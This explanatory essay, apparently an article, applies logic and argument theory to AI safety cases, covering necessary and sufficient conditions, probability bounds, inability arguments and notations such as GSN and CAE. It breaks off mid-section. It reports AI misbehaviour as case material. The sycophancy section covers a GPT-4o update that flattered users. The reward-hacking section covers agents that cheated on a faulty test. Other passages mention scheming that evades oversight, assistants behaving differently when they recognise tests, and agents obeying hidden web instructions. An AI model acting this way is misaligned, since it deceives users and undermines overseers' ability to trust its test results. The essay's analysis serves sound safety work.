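# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in Arguments That an AI System Is Safe

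## What a list of safety conditions proves

Before releasing an AI system or using it internally, a developer needs grounds for thinking that the system will not cause serious harm. The developer can set out those grounds in a safety case, a format that goes back to the British nuclear industry of the 1960s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the context in which it will operate. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

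A safety case has four parts. The top claim is what the developer wants to establish. The argument breaks the top claim into narrower claims that should together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the narrowest claims. The scope specifies the system version, setting, users and period that the case covers.

"Safe" in such a document means that the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that some risk always remains and that somebody has to decide whether to accept it. A nuclear plant, for example, cannot rule out every radioactive spill. The top claim therefore needs a threshold, a setting and a time limit. Buhl and colleagues give, as an example, a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand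 people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest a threshold of around 0.1% over a fixed "deployment window", after which the developer must argue for the system's safety again.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example, a draft safety case for an invented company called RobotCorp that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work beside people. The safety case's top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

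### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Most of the trouble in these arguments comes from inferring "the system is safe" from "the system has these properties". Two terms from logic describe this step. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) defines A as necessary for B if the absence of A guarantees the absence of B, and as sufficient for B if the presence of A guarantees the presence of B. Air is necessary for human life but far from sufficient, since a person with plenty of air can still die of thirst or cold. An uneventful flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting to Vancouver but not necessary, because one can also drive.

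A few concepts have a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Swartz gives seven for being a square. Such lists are harder to write for most things outside geometry. Swartz's example is a 1991 philosophy textbook by Thomas White, which gives five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: the player works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape is undamaged and has music on it, and the listener operates the controls correctly. White says these are together sufficient. Swartz's students easily added more: the listener must not be deaf, the tape must not be at its end, the earphones must be on or near somebody's ears, and the listener must not die before the music starts. Swartz sees no practical limit to the additions. One of White's five is not strictly necessary, since a mains adapter can replace the batteries.

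An AI coding assistant that inserts malicious code when answering ordinary requests is unsafe, so not doing that is necessary for its safety. An assistant can meet this condition and still be unsafe, for instance because it obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page it reads.

In symbols, let S stand for "the system is safe" and N₁ to Nₖ for the listed conditions. To call the conditions necessary is to assert

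If S, then N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₖ.

This is useful for stopping a release. If any one of the conditions fails, S fails too. To approve a release, the developer needs the statement that runs the other way, which logicians call the converse:

If N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₖ, then S.

The first statement can be true while the second is false, so inferring the second from the first is the converse error. An uncovered case is a situation in which every listed condition holds and the system is still unsafe. The second statement is true exactly when no uncovered case can arise. Testing N₁ or N₂ more thoroughly does not show this, so the second statement needs separate support.

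How strongly to read "if" in these conditions is disputed. On the simplest logical reading, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* notes that, oddly, this makes any truth necessary for every other statement. A safety argument needs a stronger reading, on which the guarantee covers every situation within its scope, including those that have not happened yet. A system with a spotless record could still encounter a situation that the conditions do not cover.

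The same entry distinguishes two meanings a conditional can have. "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar" may mean that Solange makes seminars good, or that she is good at picking which ones to attend. Safety conditions differ in the same way. Cutting a system off from the network removes some of its means of doing harm, whereas a good score on a safety test is only a sign of how the system will behave, and can stop being reliable when circumstances change.

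### Two uncovered cases

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks done before release: offline evaluations on prepared test sets, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the released version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or sensible answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may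 have made the model sycophantic when combined.

This is a slightly imperfect example of a case the list didn't cover. Some of the expert testers had said that the model "felt" a little off, which was a faint warning from one of the checks, and OpenAI went ahead because of the other results. But the update didn't clearly fail any condition on the list.

A list of safety conditions can also miss cases when developers test AI agents one at a time and then run them as a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only code that broke the rules could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated. The model's weights were the same throughout, and the instructions always forbade the cheat. It is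 reasonable to require that each team member seldom cheats when alone, but in this experiment, meeting that condition was almost no evidence of how the team would behave.

It gave the developer little evidence even about single agents. When Vaid added one sentence to lone agents' instructions, telling them that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated.

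One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. For that model, on those tasks, good conduct when working alone carried over to the team, but Vaid had to run the team experiment to learn this. The experiments cover a narrow range of behaviour, since every task was a programming problem with one bad test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed teams cheat, but it does refute the general inference that a team is safe if its members are safe.

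Official advice has moved in the same direction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting all the agents interact in their planned deployment configuration, over many rounds in a controlled environment, because such failures take time to emerge and spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

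### Probabilities

Developers are rarely certain that a condition holds, so the argument needs a version with probabilities. Necessary conditions give a ceiling. If safety requires Nᵢ, then safety cannot be more probable than Nᵢ, and the least probable condition sets the limit:

P(safe) ≤ min P(Nᵢ)

Nothing in this formula keeps P(safe) away from zero. For a floor, one has to count the ways in which the system can be unsafe. Either some listed condition fails, or all of them hold and the situation is an uncovered case. The probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

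P(safe) ≥ 1 − Σ P(not Nᵢ) − P(uncovered case)

This is an instance of a general theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the theorem to Suppes, who proved it in 1966, and to Adams, who built a logic of uncertain premises around it. The argument from N₁ through Nₖ to "safe" is not valid until we add the premise "if all the conditions hold, the system is safe". The uncertainty of that premise is the probability of an uncovered case. A companion theorem shows that when the premises are consistent and the argument needs each of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum. No general formula can therefore give a higher minimum for the probability of safety without more information about how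 the failures overlap.

Suppose there are five necessary conditions, each 98% likely to hold. The probability that all five hold together is 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.90 if their failures never coincide, and 0.98 if their failures always coincide. (Independent failures give about 0.904.) If the system is safe in only 80% of the situations in which all five conditions hold, then P(safe) lies between 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. The floor formula also gives 0.72, because at the lower end of the range the uncovered case has probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and 1 − 0.10 − 0.18 = 0.72.

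A developer with money to spend could improve either number.

| Each of five conditions holds | Safe when all five hold | P(safe) lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 0.72 and 0.784 |
| 99.9% | 80% | 0.796 and 0.799 |
| 98% | 95% | 0.855 and 0.931 |

Even if the developer is nearly certain that all five conditions hold, the probability that the system is safe stays just under 80%, and further testing of those conditions cannot raise it past 80%. Work on the gap between meeting the conditions and being safe raises that limit. This work is harder to plan because the developer does not know in advance what is in the gap, and the 80% figure is an assumption made for this example that no one could get from a test report.

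The floor holds whether or not the listed conditions are necessary, so a list used to approve a system only needs to be sufficient for safety. A developer may demand something stricter than safety requires, as White did with the batteries, but this wastes some effort and gives up the ceiling.

Barrett and colleagues use the same addition for harms in the RobotCorp case. They divide the allowance of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harms that involve human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They justify adding the three with a side-claim (a reason why the step is valid) that every harm scenario goes to exactly one branch. They also record an open defeater (a specific reason for doubt), which is that nobody has yet tried the sorting rule on scenarios with mixed causes.

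Overlap between the branches would not harm the arithmetic, since it only counts a harm twice. The problem would be a scenario that the people working on each branch had left to the others. At this threshold, a forgotten route to harm with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would make the top claim false even if all three branches were perfect.

### Inability arguments and the mirror image

The conditions so far have been properties that a safe system must have, but an inability argument relies on capabilities the system lacks. Clymer and colleagues define it as an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it ran on unmonitored servers with ample computing power.

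Here the logic turns round. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on conditions cites a definition by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, on which B is necessary for A when the absence of B is sufficient for the absence of A. Put harm in the place of A and some capability C in the place of B:

If harm, then C. Therefore, if no C, then no harm.

A necessary condition for harm thus supplies, by its absence, a sufficient condition for safety. The inference is valid, and it explains much of the appeal of inability arguments, since one missing capability can do the work of a long list of virtues. The burden falls on the first half of the line. *Every* route to harm has to need C. A route that does without C is an uncovered case, and its probability enters the sum as before:

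P(harm) ≤ P(the system has C) + P(harm without C)

With two capabilities, A and B, it matters a good deal how they combine.

- If every route to harm needs both A and B, a system that lacks either one is safe. The probability of harm is then at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).
- If every route needs at least one of them, but some routes need only A and others only B, the system must lack both. The probability of harm can then be as high as P(A) + P(B).

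Suppose there is a 5% chance that the testers missed capability A and a 5% chance that they missed capability B. The probability of harm is then at most 5% if harm requires both capabilities, and at most 10% if either one is enough. If there is also a route to harm that needs neither, the absence of A and B does not rule out that route. For any number of capabilities, the procedure is to list the routes and what each one needs, check that the system lacks at least one of those things for every route, and then argue that the list of routes is complete.

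Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse a Google DeepMind safety argument for RobotCorp. It claimed that to cause severe harm by scheming, an AI needs both stealth (the ability to get round oversight) and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what setting it is running in, and the ability to use that knowledge). They found that it contained no proof that every route to such harm needs both. This surprised them, because safety engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue over the list. Their table of doubts includes possible exceptions. An AI that acts faster than its overseers can respond might not need stealth, and one that tries many configurations by brute force might not need to understand its situation. If both routes are real, lacking one of the two capabilities is not enough to rule out severe harm by scheming, and an AI that was fast and could also search by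 brute force might need neither.

The standard inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, addresses the problem with the premise that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, is "sufficiently competitive" with real users, and with the AI system itself, at finding strategies for causing harm. The red team lists these strategies and designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the strategies. The developer then trains the system specifically on those tasks and shows that it still fails. The argument also has to establish that such training reliably brings out what the system can do, and that the inability will last through the deployment window.

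That premise takes the place of a proof that the list is complete. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of everything. In particular, it will probably not find the best scaffolding, the software that others may wrap around a model to extend its abilities. They suggest either arguing that advances in scaffolding will be too small to matter, or monitoring those advances and reassessing. The premise is a legitimate substitute for a proof, but it is weaker and hard to check against attackers who have not yet tried.

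The rule that lacking either capability is enough creates a further difficulty when systems are combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together.

The smallest example has three capabilities, a forbidden one and the two it jointly requires. If one agent has the first required capability and another agent has the second, each passes an inability test because it lacks the other, but together they have everything the forbidden capability requires. An inability argument therefore has to specify in its scope which other systems, tools and people the AI can work with, and the whole group has to lack the capabilities listed as missing.

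Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments of any kind will soon stop being viable for the most capable systems, because those systems will have the capabilities in question. Developers will then have to argue from the controls around a system or from its good behaviour.

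## How philosophers find unstated premises

Somebody has to look for situations that the listed conditions do not cover, whether a developer argues from missing capabilities, from controls or from good behaviour. The easiest way is to imagine them, as philosophers do when they analyse a concept. They write down the conditions for applying the concept, then try to think of a case that meets the conditions but falls outside the concept. The evidence is the imagined case and a judgement about whether the concept applies to it. One such case can refute a claim that the conditions are sufficient, but failing to think of one does not establish the claim.

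### Gettier's counterexample

In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer each published a version of the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On this view, a person knows that P exactly when P is true, they believe P, and they are justified in believing P. In the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) showed that these conditions are not sufficient.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and he counted only those in Jones's.

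*The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) explains that a case challenges an analysis's sufficiency if it fits the analysis but isn't an example of the concept. Gettier doesn't try to challenge necessity, which would require an example of the concept that doesn't fit the analysis, such as knowledge without justification.

A counterexample has premises of its own. Gettier states two in advance: a person can be justified in believing something false, and justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from a justified belief. Somebody who rejects either premise can keep the old definition. The counterexample also doesn't supply the missing condition. Smith reasons from a false belief, so one could add a fourth condition that rules this out. That would exclude Smith's case, but the claim that the four conditions are sufficient would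 require a new search for counterexamples.

The method needs some adjustment for safety arguments. Any possible counterexample, however far-fetched, refutes a definition. An uncovered case with a probability of one in a billion refutes the claim that certain conditions guarantee safety, but not the claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. A company can also be right by luck, as Smith was. Suppose its monitor would miss every attack, but nobody attacks that year. If the company had good reason to trust the monitor, its belief that the year would be safe was justified and true, but the monitor was not what kept the year safe.

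### Conditions that never run out

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked what investigators mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know it wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know it wasn't sufficient, since there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. Mackie answers that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, though other sets could also have caused one. He calls such a part an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

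Let A be the short circuit, B the inflammable material and C the sprinkler, and let the other letters stand for the ingredients of other fires. Then

Fire if and only if (A and B and not C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

If we replace "fire" with "harm", each bracket is a route to harm, and an inability argument has to show that every route is blocked. Fixing the bug behind the last incident removes A but doesn't affect D, E and F.

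Mackie points out that investigators can know that A was a cause without being able to fill in the rest of the formula. He calls such causal statements "gappy" and sees no fault in that, and he is right when the aim is to explain a fire that has already happened. But a developer who has to show that an AI system will not cause harm can't leave gaps, because the missing parts of the formula contain the cases the argument doesn't cover.

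Strictly, even the first bracket is incomplete, because it omits the condition that no nuclear explosion destroyed the earth just after the short circuit. Mackie avoids this problem by relating each cause to a causal field, the background within which the effect sometimes occurs and sometimes does not. If we ask what causes influenza in human beings in general, the virus is part of the answer. If we ask why some people fall ill when the virus is present and others don't, the virus can't be part of the answer, because it now belongs to the field. We can treat a feature as part of the field or as a condition within it, but not both at once, and the choice is largely arbitrary.

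The scope of a safety case, like a causal field, sets the background conditions that the argument takes for granted, so it is a good place to look for unstated premises. A developer who writes "for use by the company's own staff" may be assuming that users are honest, and so may not argue that the system is safe with dishonest ones. This is legitimate if somebody checks that the assumed conditions still match the deployment.

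The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into endless conditions when he tried to express common sense in logical sentences that a program could use. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, he calls this the qualification problem. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat has to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Adding more requirements makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another, as Swartz's students did with the Walkman.

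McCarthy imagines giving someone a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests using a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he learns the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

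McCarthy's remedy is to write the rule as "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it", and then to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. Circumscription formalizes this by assuming that the only things with a given property are those that must have it given the stated facts. From "A, B and C are blocks", it lets us conclude that "A, B and C are the only blocks". If we add the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary deduction, adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy treats circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention the text mentions everything relevant, but as a rule of conjecture in real life.

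"We have dealt with every hazard we know of, so the system is safe" is a conjecture of this sort, and it is only as reliable as the work that went into the list of hazards.

McCarthy also doubts that probabilities solve the problem, because people adopt the normal reading of the puzzle, with no bridge and no monster, before they have thought of the alternatives, let alone how likely they are. This is a serious objection to estimating the probability of an uncovered case, since the estimate has to include possibilities that nobody has described. A developer could count how often earlier systems failed in ways that weren't on the list, but that only helps if the new system resembles them.

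### One argument, three methods

Suppose a developer argues as follows:

*An AI coding assistant wrote no malicious code in 2,000 test tasks. So it is safe to release it to the company's programmers.*

Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument*, modelled the layout of arguments on the practice of law courts. The claim is what the speaker wants to establish, and the data are the facts offered in support. Someone who accepts the data can still ask how the speaker gets from them to the claim. The answer is a warrant, a general rule that permits the step. In Toulmin's example, "Harry was born in Bermuda" supports "Harry is a British subject" by the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how strongly the data support the claim, and a rebuttal states exceptions. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a short guide from a British defence laboratory, defines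 backing as the assurances that give the warrant its authority, which in Harry's case are the nationality laws.

The warrant for the coding assistant is something like "an assistant that writes no malicious code in 2,000 test tasks is safe for programmers to use". Writing it out reveals two steps, one from test tasks to real tasks and another from writing no malicious code to being safe in general. The second step can fail because an assistant can write harmless code and still obey hostile instructions in a web page. Good backing would be a record of how other assistants behaved in use after passing such a test. A developer without that record should choose a weaker qualifier than "so it is safe". The rebuttal could be "unless the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test".

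Reasoning is defeasible when new information can make us give up the conclusion while we keep all the premises. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of objection to such reasoning. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, after seeing many white swans and no others, we may conclude that all swans are white, and a black swan would rebut that conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom we trust, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has given us a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but no reason to think that all swans are white.

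A pilot user's report that the coding assistant leaked a password is a rebutting defeater. Evidence that the assistant can tell test tasks from real ones, and adjusts its behaviour, is an undercutting defeater. The 2,000 results are still correct, and the assistant may even be harmless, but the results no longer show that it is. The developer has to change the assistant in response to the leak, but needs better evidence if the assistant can recognise tests. Defeaters can also be defeated. If a further experiment shows that the assistant behaves the same way when it takes a task to be real, the 2,000 results are again evidence that it is harmless.

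The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, each with critical questions that a reviewer should ask. For expert opinion, the questions include whether the expert works in the right field and whether other experts agree. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, adapted the idea and proposed ten schemes for computer safety. In one, the premise is "all identified hazards are addressed" and the conclusion is "the system is acceptably safe". Its first critical question is how complete the list of hazards is. For tests under operating conditions, they ask how accurately the tests reflect real use, whether the testing is statistically significant and whether the testers carried it out properly.

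A reviewer who applies these questions to the coding assistant will compare the test tasks with the programmers' actual work and ask whether 2,000 is enough. Reviewers can ask them without having an objection in mind, which makes them useful to newcomers. But a list of questions can be incomplete too. Yuan and Kelly drew theirs from the literature on computer system safety. Their running example is an insulin pump, which doesn't recognise tests, and none of their questions about testing covers whether the system might.

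### Repairs that add nothing

A reviewer who finds a gap in an argument can always close it by adding a premise. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter of *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, Govier explains that any argument becomes deductively valid if we join its premises into one statement, CON, and add "if CON, then C", where C is the conclusion. She calls the added premise the associated conditional. It is no easier to assess than the original argument, because it only repeats the step from the premises to the conclusion.

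Here are three candidates for the coding assistant:

- If the assistant wrote no malicious code in 2,000 test tasks, it is safe to release.
- Any AI system that passes 2,000 tests is safe to release.
- The test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that the programmers will set over the next three months.

The first candidate is the associated conditional. The second generalises it, and is so sweeping that it is easy to refute and probably more than the developer meant. Govier likewise objects that generalised repairs give the critic something new to attack, though the arguer may never have accepted them. The third doesn't make the argument valid by itself, but it is useful because a reviewer can check it by comparing the test tasks with the programmers' records, and can find it false without first finding the assistant unsafe. Only an assistant that passed the tests and was unsafe would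 show the first candidate to be false.

"The assistant is safe provided nothing else goes wrong" is no better than the first candidate. McCarthy noticed that "unless something prevents it" is empty in the same way. Taken literally, it means only that a tool can be used for its purpose unless it can't.

Demanding that every step appear as a premise also leads to a regress. Govier takes the point from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts A and B, and accepts that if A and B are true then Z is true, but won't accept Z until Achilles adds the premise that these together imply Z. The longer argument then needs another such premise, and so on without end. At some point people have to use a rule of inference without listing it among the premises.

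The empty premise has one honest use, which is to mark a gap in an argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for building engineering safety arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest that software tools could attach a side-claim reading "something missing here" to every unfinished step. The side-claim makes the step formally valid, and its lack of supporting evidence reminds everyone of the gap. The formula for the minimum probability of safety marks gaps in the same way, with its term for uncovered cases.

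### Must a good argument be deductive?

Philosophers disagree about whether gaps like these are faults. Reconstructive deductivists hold that an argument that is not deductively valid as stated is incomplete, and they add premises until it is valid. A critic then only has to look for doubts about the premises. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to work this way because it leaves doubts "nowhere to hide". For example, a step that goes through a list of hazards becomes deductive only with evidence that the list is complete and that the claim can be split across its entries. Where a deductive step seems impossible, they ask engineers to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction* (Shecaira, 2018) also defends presenting deductively valid arguments with plausible premises.

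Pollock considers the idea that good reasoning must be deductive "thoroughly discredited". A wall that looks grey gives us a good reason to believe that it is grey, although it may be a white wall in dim light. Govier objects that if every argument has as unstated premises whatever would make it valid, then no argument contains a bad inference and the only possible fault is a false premise. Each argument can also be completed in indefinitely many ways, so refuting one version does little to refute the argument. The completed versions are also clumsy. Govier adds five premises to a short argument about common sense in Voltaire's time and finds that even these may not make it valid.

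Govier instead recognises several kinds of good argument. One is the conductive argument, in which the arguer weighs several separate considerations in favour of a conclusion against any that count against it. Allen (1990), in *Trudy Govier's Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, reports Govier's view that logicians have neglected such arguments, perhaps because general rules cannot fully deal with them. Allen objects that Govier would still allow deductive repair for some arguments but doesn't say which, so her own policy may lead to the same pedantry she complains of.

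OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update rested on a conductive argument, in which good results outweighed some expert testers' unease. A deductivist reviewer would have asked for the premise that let the results outweigh the unease. The premise "our evaluations measure whatever the testers are noticing" is more useful than "the results outweigh the testers' unease", which only repeats the decision. OpenAI could have checked the more useful premise by asking the testers what felt off and looking for an evaluation that covered it, but it had no evaluation for sycophancy.

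This supports the deductivists' advice on how to write an argument, but not their theory of what makes an argument good. Bermejo-Luque (2020) distinguishes deductivism as a standard for judging inferences from deductivism as a way of interpreting arguments, and rejects the first. Govier's worry about crediting people with premises they never accepted is also less serious when developers write down their own arguments, since they can decide which premises to accept.

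Even in a valid argument, the conclusion can be less certain than each premise. Pollock discusses a fair lottery with a million tickets. We have an excellent reason to think that each ticket will lose, but together those million beliefs entail that no ticket will win, even though one will. So even if every step in a safety case is valid, the developer still has to add up the doubts about its premises.

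### When a failed search is a good reason

Many safety arguments rest on somebody having looked for a problem and found none. How much this is worth depends on how likely the search was to find the problem if it existed. Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and they present a measure of this due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. For evidence e and claim c,

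weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if it is false. The weight is 1 when the evidence could not have appeared if the claim were false, and 0 when the evidence was equally likely either way. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but numbers help here.

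Suppose the claim is that the coding assistant never writes malicious code, and the evidence is that it wrote none in 2,000 independent test tasks. If the claim is true, this result was certain, but if it is false, the probability of the result depends on how often, and when, the assistant misbehaves.

| If the claim is false, the assistant writes malicious code in | Chance of 2,000 clean tests anyway | Weight of the evidence |
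|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | about 2 in a billion | 1.00 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 14% | 0.76 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 82% | 0.10 |
| real tasks only, never in tests | 100% | 0 |

The same clean record all but rules out a common fault, but it is weak evidence against a rare one and no evidence against misbehavior that occurs only outside tests. "We searched and found nothing" is therefore a good reason to believe "the assistant writes malicious code in fewer than 1 task in 100", but a poor reason to believe it never writes any. In an example from Yuan and Kelly, an insulin pump passes 400 tests without exceeding its maximum dose, and a developer concludes that it never will. If the pump gave an overdose once in every 1,000 uses, 400 tests would miss the fault about two times in three.

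A search for missing conditions is harder to assess because we usually don't know how likely a group of reviewers is to notice one. Swartz's students easily added several conditions to White's list, so one author's failure to think of more is weak evidence that there are none. A developer could make a rough estimate by removing a known condition from a finished argument and counting how many reviewers notice, though the estimate would only apply to gaps of that sort.

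*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. They can do this only for doubts that somebody has raised. To judge whether others remain, a reader has to rely on who searched for them, how they searched, and how often similar searches have missed something.

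## Engineering methods for exposing missing conditions

Safety engineers use notations to lay out an argument, and hazard analyses to search a system for ways it could cause harm. A good notation has a separate place for the claim that nothing is missing from the argument, so a reviewer can ask for evidence of it. A hazard analysis can find a way the system could cause harm that the argument leaves out.

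Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The assistant reads email, checks invoices and sends payments through the bank. Its developer lists four properties:

1. It takes instructions only from the company's finance staff.
2. It pays an invoice only if the invoice matches an order on file.
3. It asks a manager to approve any payment above $1,000.
4. It stops making payments when the finance staff tell it to.

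The developer concludes that the assistant is safe. Let us grant that it has all four properties and ask whether they are enough.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents a safety argument as a diagram. Goals, in rectangles, are the claims. Strategies, in parallelograms, describe how the argument breaks a goal into the narrower goals beneath it. Solutions, in circles, point to evidence such as test reports. Authors can also add assumptions, which they accept without argument, and justifications, which explain why they consider a strategy reasonable.

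The developer's top goal would be "the assistant is safe". The strategy "argue over the assistant's safety properties" would sit below it, followed by one goal for each of the four properties, each with a test report. No box contains the claim that the four properties are enough to make the assistant safe, because that assumption is built into the strategy's wording. The diagram still looks finished because every branch ends in evidence.

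Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), point out the same gap in an argument about the keypad of a medical device. The top goal is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. The argument divides this goal by possible source of error into three subgoals: people seldom press several keys at once, the markings are unambiguous, and a single press seldom registers twice. This step relies on an unwritten rule that if the designers have dealt with every error they identified, they have dealt with every error, and the rule fails if they missed one.

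A GSN author could best state the missing claim as a fifth goal, "these four properties are enough to prevent unacceptable harm", because a goal without evidence leaves the diagram visibly unfinished. Writing it as an assumption, such as "no other properties matter", also makes it visible, but nobody then has to support it. A justification such as "we took the list from the company's security policy" explains where the list came from but gives no reason to think it is complete.

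*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes an extension to GSN that lets reviewers attach a challenge to a box or to an arrow between boxes. A reviewer of the payment assistant could challenge the arrows from the four properties to the top goal without disputing any of the properties. Experts must judge how far a successful challenge affects the rest of the diagram.

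### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation. A claim corresponds to a goal in GSN, and an argument node to a strategy. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps from them. There are five, and each generally comes with a side-claim about when the step is valid. The payment assistant could need all five:

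| Building block | Claim | Support for the claim | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion: makes a vague claim precise | The assistant is safe | Its wrong payments will total less than $50,000 over the next three months | No other harm matters for this decision |
| Decomposition: splits a claim into parts | Its wrong payments will total less than $50,000 | It has the four properties | Every wrong payment would breach at least one of the four properties |
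| Substitution: carries a claim from one thing or property to another | In real use, it takes instructions only from finance staff | In a test office, it took instructions only from finance staff | The test office resembles the real one in everything that affects whom the assistant obeys |
| Calculation: works out one value from others | At most 1 in 5,000 false invoices gets paid | The assistant misses 1 in 100 and the manager misses 1 in 50 | The manager is no more likely to miss the invoices that the assistant missed |
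| Evidence incorporation: connects evidence to what it measures | In the test office, it ignored all 3,000 instructions from outsiders | The test logs | The logs are complete and come from the version that the company will use |

Writing the side-claims raises doubts. The argument covers only wrong payments, so the company has to deal with leaked bank passwords in another argument or admit that this one doesn't cover them. The calculation fails if the manager trusts the assistant and approves whatever it forwards. The company then pays 1 in 100 false invoices, fifty times as many as claimed.

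The side-claim for decomposition is the claim missing from the developer's list. It resembles Govier's associated conditional but is worded so that the developer can test it. The company can collect the wrong payments it made before it had an assistant and check which of the four properties each would have breached.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires that when a step goes through a list of hazards, its side-claim cover both the completeness of the list and the consideration of hazards in combination as well as one at a time. The paper also splits the use of evidence into two steps. The first, evidence incorporation, establishes only what somebody measured, such as how the assistant behaved in the test office. The second, usually a substitution, goes from that measurement to a useful claim, such as how the assistant will behave at work. Anyone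 who merges the two steps can easily overlook the side-claim about the test office.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 adopts these five blocks and asks authors to make every step deductive where they can:

If the side-claim and all the narrower claims are true, then the claim above them is true.

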